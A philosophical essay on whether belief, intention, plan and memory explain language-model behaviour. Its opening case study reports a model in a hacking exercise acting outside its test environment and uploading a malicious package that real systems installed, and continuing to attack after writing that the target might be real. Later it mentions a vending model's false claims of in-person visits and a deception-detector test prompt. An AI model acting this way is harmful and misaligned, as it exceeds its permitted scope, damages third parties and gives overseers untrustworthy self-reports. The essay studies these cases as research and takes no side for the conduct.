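# Belief, Intention, Plan and Memory as Explanations of AI Behaviour

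## Mental words, folk psychology and language models

People explain one another's behaviour by saying what they believe, want, intend, plan and remember, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Engineers, journalists and users now apply the same words to AI systems, especially language models (neural networks that continue a text piece by piece) and the agents that companies build on them. The question of whether these words explain anything about a machine is older than language models and has no agreed answer.

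One short explanation illustrates most of the difficulty of applying mental words to language models. The AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a made-up company and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that it did. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains this roughly as one would explain a person's blunder, by saying that the model believed the test was a simulation.

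Anyone who offers that explanation claims that the model was in a state with the content "this is a simulation" and that this state helped to produce the upload. Because the content was false, the explanation also partly excuses the model. Anthropic did at first class the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend).

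The explanation also makes testable predictions. If the model attacked only because it believed the registry was fake, good evidence that the registry was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this in a longer assessment that September. Its researchers edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from chosen points in the transcript. Just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs of a real network raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the test environment stayed near 45%. Uploads by the original route fell to zero only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then the model looked for a simulated route in 22% of reruns. Anthropic now thought it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based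 solely on what Claude said it believed".

This doesn't quite refute the original explanation. A belief predicts an action only together with a desire, and a model that believed the network was fake would have behaved much like one that didn't much care whether it was real. The explicit warning did change what the model did, so something like a belief about the network probably affected its behaviour. But over a wide range of evidence, what the model wrote about its situation did not reliably predict what it did next. Anthropic's revised explanation, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", also describes the model in mental terms.

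Someone could fully accept the July explanation and still not know what the belief consisted of inside the network, or whether the believer was the network, that one run of it, or the character whose voice it wrote in. They also wouldn't know whether any experience was involved.

### The practice and the theory behind it

In a passage quoted in *Folk psychology and Alexa*, the philosopher Paul Churchland described folk psychology as the prescientific framework that all normally socialised humans use to understand, predict, explain and manipulate the behaviour of humans and the higher animals. His list of its concepts includes belief, memory and intention.

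The phrase "folk psychology" also has a second meaning, and much confusion comes from switching between the two. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, began with things that ordinary adults can do. They describe people in mental terms (Columbus believed that the earth was round). They explain actions (Anna is looking through the peep-hole because she thinks someone is at the door). They predict, usually correctly, that a motorist will stop at a red light. They also anticipate behaviour without saying anything, as when an umpire sees a furious manager coming and backs away. And they readily accept generalisations, such as that a person who wants a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one.

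The claim that a theory lies behind these skills goes further than the claim that people have them. On what Stich and Ravenscroft call an internal account, the theory is a body of mostly unconscious information in the head that people use to predict and explain. On an external account, the theory is only a systematic statement of the generalisations people accept, and may have nothing to do with how they arrive at predictions.

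The difference matters to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist because they belong to a false theory, as phlogiston did. If people have in their heads only a set of instructions for making predictions, with no statements in it, those instructions could work badly but could not be false. On the internal account, the eliminativist would then have nothing to refute.

Success in predicting an AI's behaviour with mental words is weak evidence for any theory. A programmer may correctly predict that an agent will ask for a password "because it thinks the file is locked" and still learn little about what happens in the network. Some philosophers hold a rival to the theory view, that we predict others by simulation, feeding imagined beliefs and desires into our own decision-making and seeing what decision results. Stich and Ravenscroft doubted this, but to the extent that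 people do work this way, their predictions depend on the other party deciding much as they would, which we are not entitled to assume about a language model.

Most of the states in question are propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* gives their standard form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude, and P is a proposition expressed by a complete sentence. In "the agent believes that the network is fake", the subject is the agent, the attitude is believing, and the proposition is that the network is fake. The agent could also hope or fear that the network is fake, or intend that it be fake, which would change the attitude but not the proposition. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. A belief that doesn't match the world is therefore wrong, whereas a desire or intention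 that doesn't match requires the world to change.

Memory and planning are harder to describe as attitudes to propositions than belief and intention are. A person can remember that the door was locked, which is such an attitude, but can also remember a face or how to swim. A plan may be a set of intentions or a list of steps on paper. Using one word for these different things causes few problems with humans, who usually have all the capacities involved, but more with machines, which may have one without the others.

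### Usefulness, truth and consciousness

People often use evidence that bears on one of three questions to argue about another: whether it is useful to describe a model as believing things, whether the model literally believes them, and whether it is conscious.

The usefulness of mental words is the easiest thing to test about them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a model's outputs fit a single underlying belief state that could be used to predict them. It finds that attributing beliefs to a model can be a useful abstraction, but explicitly does not address what would justify using the word "belief" literally.

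A critic can accept all this and still say that such talk is a useful fiction about a mechanism. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) answers this objection with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It argues that if this strategy is useful, perhaps even indispensable, its success is at least good evidence that the system really is such an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the same stance as a pragmatic strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. The two papers disagree about what it is to have a belief, and more predictive success would not settle that. Calling the system a mechanism would not settle it either, since a brain is presumably a mechanism too.

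Belief and desire are distinct from consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main philosophical accounts of belief and desire and concludes that a wide range of them would allow such states in agents built on language models. Some accounts make certain feelings part of belief, but the paper questions whether this requirement is well motivated. Readers who accept it need to decide whether a system is conscious before deciding whether it has beliefs, while others can treat the two questions separately.

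### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, typically billions of numbers, to reduce the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens that actually came next in a vast body of text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that the resulting network approximates how language continues given what has come before, rather than storing a table of canned completions. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights.

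Each new token takes one forward pass through the network. Every token in the text becomes a long list of numbers, which the network's layers transform in sequence. The temporary numbers this produces are called activations. The network uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. A separate routine then picks a token, either the most likely one or a weighted random draw, and the software appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

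So any single reply may be one of many the model could have produced, which matters when someone explains that reply by a belief. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, which the July post presented as encouraging. When the researchers restarted the model from that point and let it run for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns.

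Attention is the step that carries information from one position in the text to another. At each position $t$, a layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the query with the keys at every position up to $t$, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

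Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. If a password appeared 2,000 tokens ago and the text now reads "the password is", attention can put most of the weight on the password's position. A layer runs many such comparisons in parallel.

In the standard design, a position never draws on later ones, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The software stores them in the attention cache, and each pass computes only the newest position and looks up the rest. The model can therefore reuse much of its earlier computation at each token instead of starting from the bare text. But the same weights would compute the same cache again from the same text, apart from rounding, so the text so far and the weights determine the model's state at any point in a conversation.

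The model's context is the text it can take into account, up to a maximum length. It may contain the developer's instructions, the conversation, documents the software fetched, and the model's own earlier output.

A freshly pretrained model will continue a text in almost any voice. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example answers and on signals derived from human preferences. Lin points out that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the assistant is not a neutral model with a filter on top. The training also encourages replies in a reassuring first person. A chatbot's "I think" therefore partly reflects how its makers wanted it to sound, which is one reason to hesitate before reading it as a report of what it thinks. The same caution applies to the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer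 or act, which Anthropic's July explanation had relied on heavily.

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop. The surrounding software reads the model's output, carries out any command in it, such as a search or a line of code, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The Mythos 5 run continued like this for 1,881 actions. Lin observes that the loop can work as a decision-making controller, although each call is still next-token prediction. To show how much the model's surroundings matter, Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

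Lin concludes that these systems lack unified beliefs or intentions and that such words should stand only for carefully specified functional roles. The recommendation is sensible, but the mechanics alone don't establish that the systems lack these states. Belief doesn't appear in a description of passes and caches, but it wouldn't appear in a description of neurons either, and people have beliefs.

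### Mental words in AI before language models

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had faced that problem with ordinary computer programs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he imagined having a program's complete listing, from which one could in principle work out everything it would do. He gave six reasons for still speaking of its beliefs. One usually cannot observe the program's present state directly, and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow. Beliefs may support general statements that no finite number of simulations would yield, and they may be easier to follow than the code. They are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults. The difference between two programs may also be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe. All six reasons concern the limits of the person explaining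 the program. They apply with more force to a language model because nobody can read its weights, even though they are a complete listing.

McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He chose his notorious example, the thermostat, because ascribing beliefs to it is legitimate but nearly useless. In his account, a thermostat has three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its beliefs. McCarthy admitted that people can understand thermostats without any of this and that the example was partly meant to provoke. It did provoke the philosopher John Searle, whose reply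 is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage, but he counted the claim among exaggerations made on behalf of the computer.

McCarthy tried to say what makes an ascription good. He wrote $B(s, p)$ for "the machine, in state $s$, believes the sentence $p$", without assuming that the machine stores any sentences. He then set conditions on the whole set of ascriptions. The beliefs should include fairly obvious consequences of one another, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly as information comes in. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe what it asserts, unless one also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. Ascribing fewer beliefs is better than ascribing more, which rules out ascribing any to stones.

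Mythos 5 is a hard case by these conditions, because its assertions support one ascription but its insensitivity to evidence counts against that ascription. McCarthy expected that systems of practical interest would rarely have equally good but radically different ascriptions, but this looks less likely to hold for language models.

He also described a problem in his own house. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both hypotheses were wrong, because the cause was a stuck valve, but ascribing beliefs to the thermostats had at least given him hypotheses specific enough to be shown wrong.

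Three years earlier, Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, had attacked a different habit in his own field, which he called wishful mnemonics. Programmers named parts of their programs after mental abilities and then credited the parts with those abilities. Calling a main loop UNDERSTAND can lead everyone, starting with its author, to suppose that it understands. The programs of the day stored knowledge as labelled nodes with links between them. HAPPINESS might have an "is a" link to STATE-OF-MIND, but neither node contained anything except its name. McDermott's remedy, which the essay *Truly Part of You* quotes, was to replace a suggestive name such as HAPPINESS with a meaningless symbol such as G1073, so that the programmer could see whether the system still looked impressive.

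McCarthy and McDermott were talking about different things. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a whole machine because of how it behaves, and no part of his thermostat is labelled "belief". McDermott objected to labels that a program's behaviour did not justify. His objection hardly applies to a language model's weights, which carry no labels, but it does apply to the software around the model, where engineers speak of an agent's "memory", its "plan" and its "thinking". If one renames the memory G1073, what remains in many products is stored text that the software copies back into the context. Calling this memory may be justified, but it requires an argument.

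In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) wrote that few people in AI would by then literally have attributed beliefs to their systems, yet psychological words were spreading through research papers. They accepted words such as "learning", which are broad enough for both machines and animals. They worried about "rich psychological terms" such as awareness, perception, agency and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others), which have long and contested histories in the study of humans and animals.

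Shevlin and Halina's example was ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict how simple agents would move around a grid. It passed a version of the false-belief test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child or an ape understands that someone else is mistaken. But psychologists would say that ToMnet read behaviour and did not attribute mental states. Shevlin and Halina thought this made the result more interesting, because it showed that a system can pass the test by reading behaviour alone. They added that access to a machine's workings doesn't by itself settle which word applies, because scientists still dispute what underlies the same capacities in adult humans.

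They also worried that words like "agent" and "motivation" carry moral and legal connotations that a technical author may not intend, and that familiar words can hide what is new. Machine vision in 2019 outperformed people at interpreting some medical images but made errors that no person would make, so a new term might describe it better than "perception" does.

Their judgement that "memory" was a safe word now looks mistaken. They thought nobody was likely to confuse its computing sense with its psychological one, but two of Lin's six misconceptions of 2026 involve that confusion. Some users think a chatbot learns from every conversation, and others think it retains nothing. Both groups overlook the difference between what is in the weights, what is in the context, and what the product has stored elsewhere.

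## When a mental description counts as an explanation

Whether "the model believed it was in a simulation" explains anything depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers have several theories of belief. Three machines illustrate how these theories differ. The first is a thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch. The second is a chess program, which searches through possible continuations of the game, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. The third is a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

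### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how people can know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores the design as well. They work out what the thing ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to find out, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. This saves a lot of work, but the prediction fails if the thing isn't rational in the relevant way.

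As McCarthy admitted, describing a thermostat in mental terms saves no effort. "It will close the switch below 20 degrees" is a design-stance prediction and works without any talk of wants. A mental description does save effort with a chess program. The program's code determines every move, but nobody could follow it by hand through millions of positions. A moderately good player can predict at once that the program will take an undefended queen, just by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

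The design stance helps less with a chatbot, because developers design the training procedure and not the algorithm it produces. The description "it continues text plausibly" doesn't predict which of many plausible continuations will appear. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), published in *Frontiers in Psychology*, observes that people can predict an assistant's reply by treating the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, with beliefs and goals to match. The forum essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* calls the intentional stance practically indispensable for evaluating models by their behaviour. That may be too strong, because the design-stance description "it gives the kind of answer that human raters preferred during training" predicts many of the same replies.

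Dennett didn't regard the intentional stance as a mere convenience. He held that it picks out real patterns, and he had a fairly precise idea of what makes a pattern real: some description of the data is more economical than listing the data item by item. Let $D$ be the record of a system's behaviour, $M$ a description of the system, and $L$ length in bits. In the notation of information theory, the condition is then roughly

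$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of the corrections one needs to recover the record from what the description predicts. Suppose the record lists a chess program's moves in ten thousand games. "It tries to win and sees four moves ahead" won't yield every move, but it makes most legal moves in most positions unlikely, so the list of corrections is much shorter than the full list. An observer who predicted every move from the voltages in the chip, and never noticed this, would have missed something true about the program.

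The condition allows for errors, so two descriptions that attribute different beliefs may compress the same record about equally well, each with its own exceptions. Dennett accepted that there might then be no further fact about which beliefs the system has. The two accounts of Mythos 5, false belief and indifference, were in roughly this position until Anthropic's reruns added cases where their predictions differ.

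### Interpretationism

Interpretationism turns the strategy into a theory of what beliefs are. Applied to chatbots, the argument is:

1. A system has the beliefs and desires that the best explanation of its behaviour as a whole attributes to it.
2. The best explanation of a chatbot's behaviour attributes beliefs and desires to it.
3. So the chatbot has beliefs and desires.

The first premise is the theory and the second is an empirical claim. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how the attribution works. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Beliefs and desires therefore have to be attributed together.

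Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, came to interpretationism through a puzzle about names. They first defended the view that a language model is like a printing press, whose output has meaning only because people gave meaning to the text it draws on. But a model can draw a picture in typed characters and invent a name for one part of it. No human ever used that name for that thing, so its reference can't come from the training text and seems to require that the model intended to refer to something. Interpretationism allows that the model has such intentions if attributing them is the most manageable way to explain its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this requires only the right patterns in behaviour overall, not intelligence, consciousness or an internal part that matches each belief. Goldstein and Lederman have since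 applied the same theory to ChatGPT. David Chalmers keeps the definition but calls the resulting states "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are beliefs.

According to *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Without this condition, the theory would seem to give thermostats beliefs, since one can predict a thermostat perfectly by supposing that it wants a warm room. The condition excludes the thermostat but keeps the chess program. Dennett accepted that result, "gladly paying the price of a few recalcitrant intuitions" for a general theory. *Three frameworks* is more critical, pointing out that a chess program's "beliefs" concern one game and are useless outside it, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost anything people write about and can combine them.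 Because this difference is one of range, it is better evidence that systems can be believers to different degrees than that there is a sharp line between the chess program and the language model.

The philosopher Ned Block posed a harder case by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. Interpreting the machine as intelligent would fit its behaviour perfectly, yet few people would say that it thinks. Millière and Buckner (2026) reply in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models aren't machines of this kind. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. This answers the worry about language models, but Block's machine is still a counterexample to interpretationism because it only has to be possible. An interpretationist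 must either accept that it has beliefs or admit that something inside a system matters.

### Training on human text

The comparison with neurons applies again to the sceptics' claim that next-token prediction leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. *Three frameworks* calls their reasoning the architectural redundancy argument and refines the reply using the work of David Marr, who studied vision at three levels: what a system computes, by which algorithm, and in what physical medium. Descriptions at different levels don't compete. Human temperature sense, for instance, serves to tell too hot from too cold, works by comparing the firing rates of warm and cold sensors, and is made of nerves. Millière and Buckner call the sceptics' inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does.

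The mechanism still matters for some mental terms. By some estimates, around 4% of people report no mental imagery, yet they accurately answer questions about rotated objects. Psychologists say that these people do the task without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. *Three frameworks* therefore calls imagery a "deep" concept, meaning that it depends on how a system does something. It calls belief and desire "shallow" because they depend mostly on patterns of behaviour. If that is right, an argument that a chatbot has beliefs doesn't also show that it feels pain or nausea.

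A more serious difficulty is that models are trained on human text. People constantly write about what they think and want, so a network that learns to continue their writing will produce such talk whether or not it has matching mental states. The training already explains the talk, so the supposed beliefs would add nothing to the explanation. *Three frameworks* takes this causal redundancy argument seriously, at least for what models say about themselves. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending business in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would wear "a blue blazer and a red tie" to deliver goods.

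The reply is that how a system came to behave in a certain way doesn't settle how it works now. Evolution led people to act as if they have beliefs, presumably by giving them beliefs. Training might have done something similar, since a good way to predict what people write is to keep track of what they are writing about. The objection does show that human-sounding talk alone is poor evidence, for interpretationists as well as everyone else. Better evidence would come from behaviour that imitation wouldn't produce, or from inside the network.

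### Representationalism and the inside of the model

Representationalists start from the success of folk psychology. Jerry Fodor argued that folk psychology predicts people's behaviour too well for its success to be luck, and that the best explanation is that beliefs and desires are real states in the head. *AI Wellbeing* describes his account as setting three conditions on these states: they must have contents that the world can match or fail to match, they must have effects, and the ordinary generalisations about belief and desire must be largely true of them. On this view, a system with no such states has no beliefs, however well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

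The thermostat's metal strip carries information about the temperature and moves a switch, but hardly any of the ordinary generalisations apply to it. It can't combine what it registers with other information or draw a conclusion. The chess program is a better candidate for having beliefs, because it stores the position of every piece and uses this to choose its moves. Dennett objected that another of its apparent beliefs isn't stored in this way. An opponent may rightly say that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its code or data represents this and the tendency results from many other features together. Fodor replied that a system doesn't have to represent the rules it follows, only the things it applies them to. This answers the objection, but it means that a description can predict play well without naming anything the theory counts as a belief.

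Goldstein and Levinstein took five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and looked for evidence on whether language models meet each one. To count as a representation, an internal state should carry information about something, affect what the system does, and take part in recognisable reasoning. Its relations to other states should mirror relations among the things represented, and some process of selection should have given it its function.

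The main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the model itself tracks the board, because the probes could have worked out the position from activations that recorded only the past moves. So the researchers edited the activations to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

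The evidence on the other conditions is more varied. GPT-3, a text-only model, was given examples that linked shades of red to numerical colour codes and could then assign codes to shades of blue, which suggests that it had learned how colours relate to one another. A network trained on a form of addition first memorised its examples, scoring 100% on them but badly on new ones. Much later, it learned a general method that worked on both. Training also selects weights that reduce error, somewhat as evolution selects useful traits. Unlike random mutation, training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference affects whether a state has a function.

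They use the same material against sceptics. They answer the charge that a text-only system has no contact with the world by arguing that cats cause text about cats, and that text causes states in the model. A barometer also represents a coming storm, though it neither causes the storm nor is caused by it. They answer the charge that models merely memorise with a result from Li and colleagues, who trained Othello-GPT on games from only three of the four possible opening moves. The model played just as well in games that began with the fourth.

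Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, and the editing experiment is strong evidence for this in Othello-GPT. It is less clear how far the conclusion extends. Other researchers found that Othello-GPT seems to compute board positions from moves using many narrow and sometimes conflicting rules, and a model of a small closed game is an easier case than a model of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representation comes in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions to some extent.

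A representation counts as a belief only if it combines with desires and guides action. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether AI systems' representations meet this condition. As evidence in favour, they cite GPT-3, which made more generous offers in a bargaining game after it had played the receiving side, and coding agents, which now break a large task into parts, test their work and revise it when it fails. But an agent's goals usually come from a user's prompt, and many agents begin each session with no record of the last, although this applies less to products that store notes. They consider instability the most serious threat to the case for belief, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce quite different behaviour.

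Two replies to the problem of instability have been suggested. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent that plays chess in one conversation never had the interest in poetry shown in another. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. A hidden goal is risky as an explanation because almost any output could count as an attempt to please someone, so it would need support from a prediction that could fail.

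Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representationalist's question to be easier to settle than the interpretationist's, because researchers can inspect every number in a network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues against looking for beliefs in internal states alone and recommends starting from behaviour. The two positions are closer than they sound. The Othello experiment, for example, relied on both internal evidence from the probe and behavioural evidence from the change in the model's moves.

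### Dispositionalism and degrees of belief

A person who believes that there is milk in the fridge is disposed to say so, go to the fridge when making tea, conclude that nobody needs to go to the shop, and feel surprised if there is none. Dispositionalists hold that having the belief consists in having dispositions like these. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes feelings among them, and adds that a system may have some of the usual dispositions and lack the rest. On this view, therefore, some systems are borderline believers, and it is neither simply true nor simply false that they believe something.

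The thermostat has one disposition from the set. The chess program has many, but they are confined to the board. A chatbot will state a belief, rephrase it and draw conclusions from it, but whether it can feel surprise is unknown, and without tools it can do little besides write. *AI Wellbeing* notes that, on Schwitzgebel's view, a system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Dispositionalists who leave feelings out can attribute beliefs more readily. The paper's example is an agent in Smallville, a simulated village whose inhabitants each run on a language model with a file of written memories. The agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and worked their answers into its plans. It behaved the way an agent that wanted a successful party would, and a representationalist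 could also point to the sentence in a file that states this desire.

Attributing a belief to someone can explain an act because the belief covers far more than that act. If a man goes to the fridge for milk because he believes there is some in it, we can also infer what he would say if asked and what would surprise him. This answers the objection that dispositions don't explain, and that saying a man fetched milk because he was disposed to fetch it is like saying opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. The attribution is informative to the extent that the dispositions occur together. In Mythos 5 some of them did not, since the model often wrote that its target might be real and kept attacking it.

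The third position in *Three frameworks* builds on this idea of partial belief and treats language models as "minimal cognitive agents". It suggests rating belief-like states on several scales, such as how well they respond to evidence, how freely they enter into reasoning and how much feeling attaches to them. Human beliefs already differ on all three. People with Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet they often don't work out who did it or why. Whether a language model's states count as beliefs may also depend on what the classification is for. Similarly, a biologist who studies vertebrate vision will treat the type of light-detecting cell as essential, but one who studies vision in general won't, because insect eyes use a different type. This is a reasonable way to avoid an all-or-nothing answer, but unless somebody shows that the broader category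 supports useful generalisations, calling a state "belief-like" only records that it resembles a belief in some respects.

### Useful pretence

Fictionalists accept that mental talk about machines is useful but deny that it is true. Readers can say what Sherlock Holmes believes, and predict what he will do next, without supposing that he exists. If chatbots lack what real belief requires, but talking about their beliefs helps people deal with them, then such talk is best understood as a similar pretence. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) develops a view of this sort for chatbots' output. The pretence must be a serious one, since Mallory notes that chatbots already provide vital health information. This account seems exactly right for the thermostat, and many people would extend it to the chess program.

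*Three frameworks* discusses a close relative of fictionalism, the view that language models merely play roles. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, which lets users draw on folk psychology without taking it literally, though they made no strong claim about what underlies the character. *Three frameworks* objects that role-play normally needs an actor, a point that Shanahan and colleagues and Goldstein and Lederman had also recognised. Folk psychology works on Sherlock Holmes because Conan Doyle had a mind and knew how a detective might reason. If there is no mind behind the chatbot's character, nothing explains why the pretence works.

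A fictionalist can answer that the minds behind the character are those of the millions of people who wrote the training text. *Three frameworks* compares this to the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result often makes sense although nobody planned it. The comparison suits a freshly pretrained model, which drifts between voices, but it works less well for an assistant, which keeps to one character while it searches the web, interprets photographs and works with other agents.

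Anthropic's persona selection model offers a mechanism for that consistency. On this account, a language model learns to predict many kinds of character in pretraining, further training brings out one of them, and that character's traits strongly influence the assistant's behaviour. A fictionalist can therefore accept that the character is coherent without supposing that there is an actor behind it. But to play the character consistently, the network must hold information about what the character believes and use it to choose the next words, which is close to what a representationalist requires for belief. The two sides would still disagree about whether the belief belongs to anything.

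### The argument from answering questions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend the boldest position, that language models have the full range of beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary judgements about what chatbots do, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein take existing theories of belief and check whether models satisfy them. As Millière and Buckner summarise Cappelen and Dever's argument, people are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and by the same everyday standard ChatGPT answers questions. Answering is something one does on purpose, in the light of what one takes to be true, so it requires beliefs and intentions. Whatever justifies saying that ChatGPT answers questions therefore also justifies saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

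Nobody thinks a thermostat answers questions, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The chess program is a harder case. Players naturally say that it attacked a knight or set a trap, and setting a trap, like answering a question, requires intentions. But people also say that a cash machine refused their card. The argument needs some way to tell literal descriptions from loose ones, and everyday usage doesn't obviously provide one.

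In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reason in the opposite direction. They hold that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. On that view, ChatGPT has never answered a question. Both sides agree that real answers require intentions, but each treats as obvious what the other denies. It would help to know whether the other things that come with answering are present, such as standing by the answer when someone rephrases the question, or acting on it, but more examples of fluent replies won't help.

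### Three tests for a mental word

We can test a particular mental description without first choosing between these theories. The first test is whether it predicts new behaviour better than a description without the mental word. The behaviour must be new because almost any transcript will fit some story about beliefs after the fact. The non-mental description must also be a good one. "It wants to win" predicts a chess program's moves better than anything a human opponent could work out from its code, whereas "it wants the room warm" predicts a thermostat's behaviour no better than "it closes the switch below 20 degrees". For a chatbot, the alternative might be that it repeats what is in its context, or that it produces what raters liked. A mental description that predicts no better than these has explained little.

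A good explanation should also show what to change to get different behaviour. If a model acts on a belief, then changing that belief, through evidence in the context or by editing activations, should change what the model does. Othello-GPT's beliefs about the squares of its board meet this standard. Saying that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early" does poorly, because it predicts the program's play but doesn't show the programmer which part of the code to alter.

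The remaining test is whether the other conclusions we would draw about a person also hold. When a colleague says she believes a file is safe to delete, we assume that she would say the same tomorrow, that she would hesitate if someone showed her the file was in use, and perhaps that she is answerable for the mistake. People draw such conclusions without noticing, so a word that helps them predict behaviour can still mislead them. When Anthropic's vending model said it would deliver the goods itself, a listener would ordinarily have concluded that someone would come to the door, but the model had no way to deliver anything in person.

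## Belief as a pattern in what a model says and does

A colleague who says a file is safe to delete may know this, may think so with some doubt, or may only be repeating what the help desk told her. Listeners can usually tell which from what else she says and does. They have less evidence with a language model, so it helps to first distinguish belief from related ideas such as knowledge and repetition.

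Knowledge, as philosophers normally use the word, requires truth. Nobody can know that a file is safe to delete if deleting it will crash the server, though someone could believe it. People also say that an encyclopedia contains a lot of knowledge about Africa without meaning that it has beliefs. Confidence comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. Two people may both believe that it won't rain, with credences of 0.6 and 0.95, and only the less confident one packs an umbrella.

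Saying something requires neither knowledge nor belief. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026), discusses how the philosopher Keith Frankish distinguishes repeating a sentence word for word from being committed to it, so that it guides what the person does later. Frankish thinks chatbots can have something like this commitment, but in a shallower form, because they do little other than talk.

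Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, encountered the same distinction while looking for examples of AI deception. Their paper, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describes a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent at a secure facility, after an incident that nobody else knows about. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, but it also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers told the model it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

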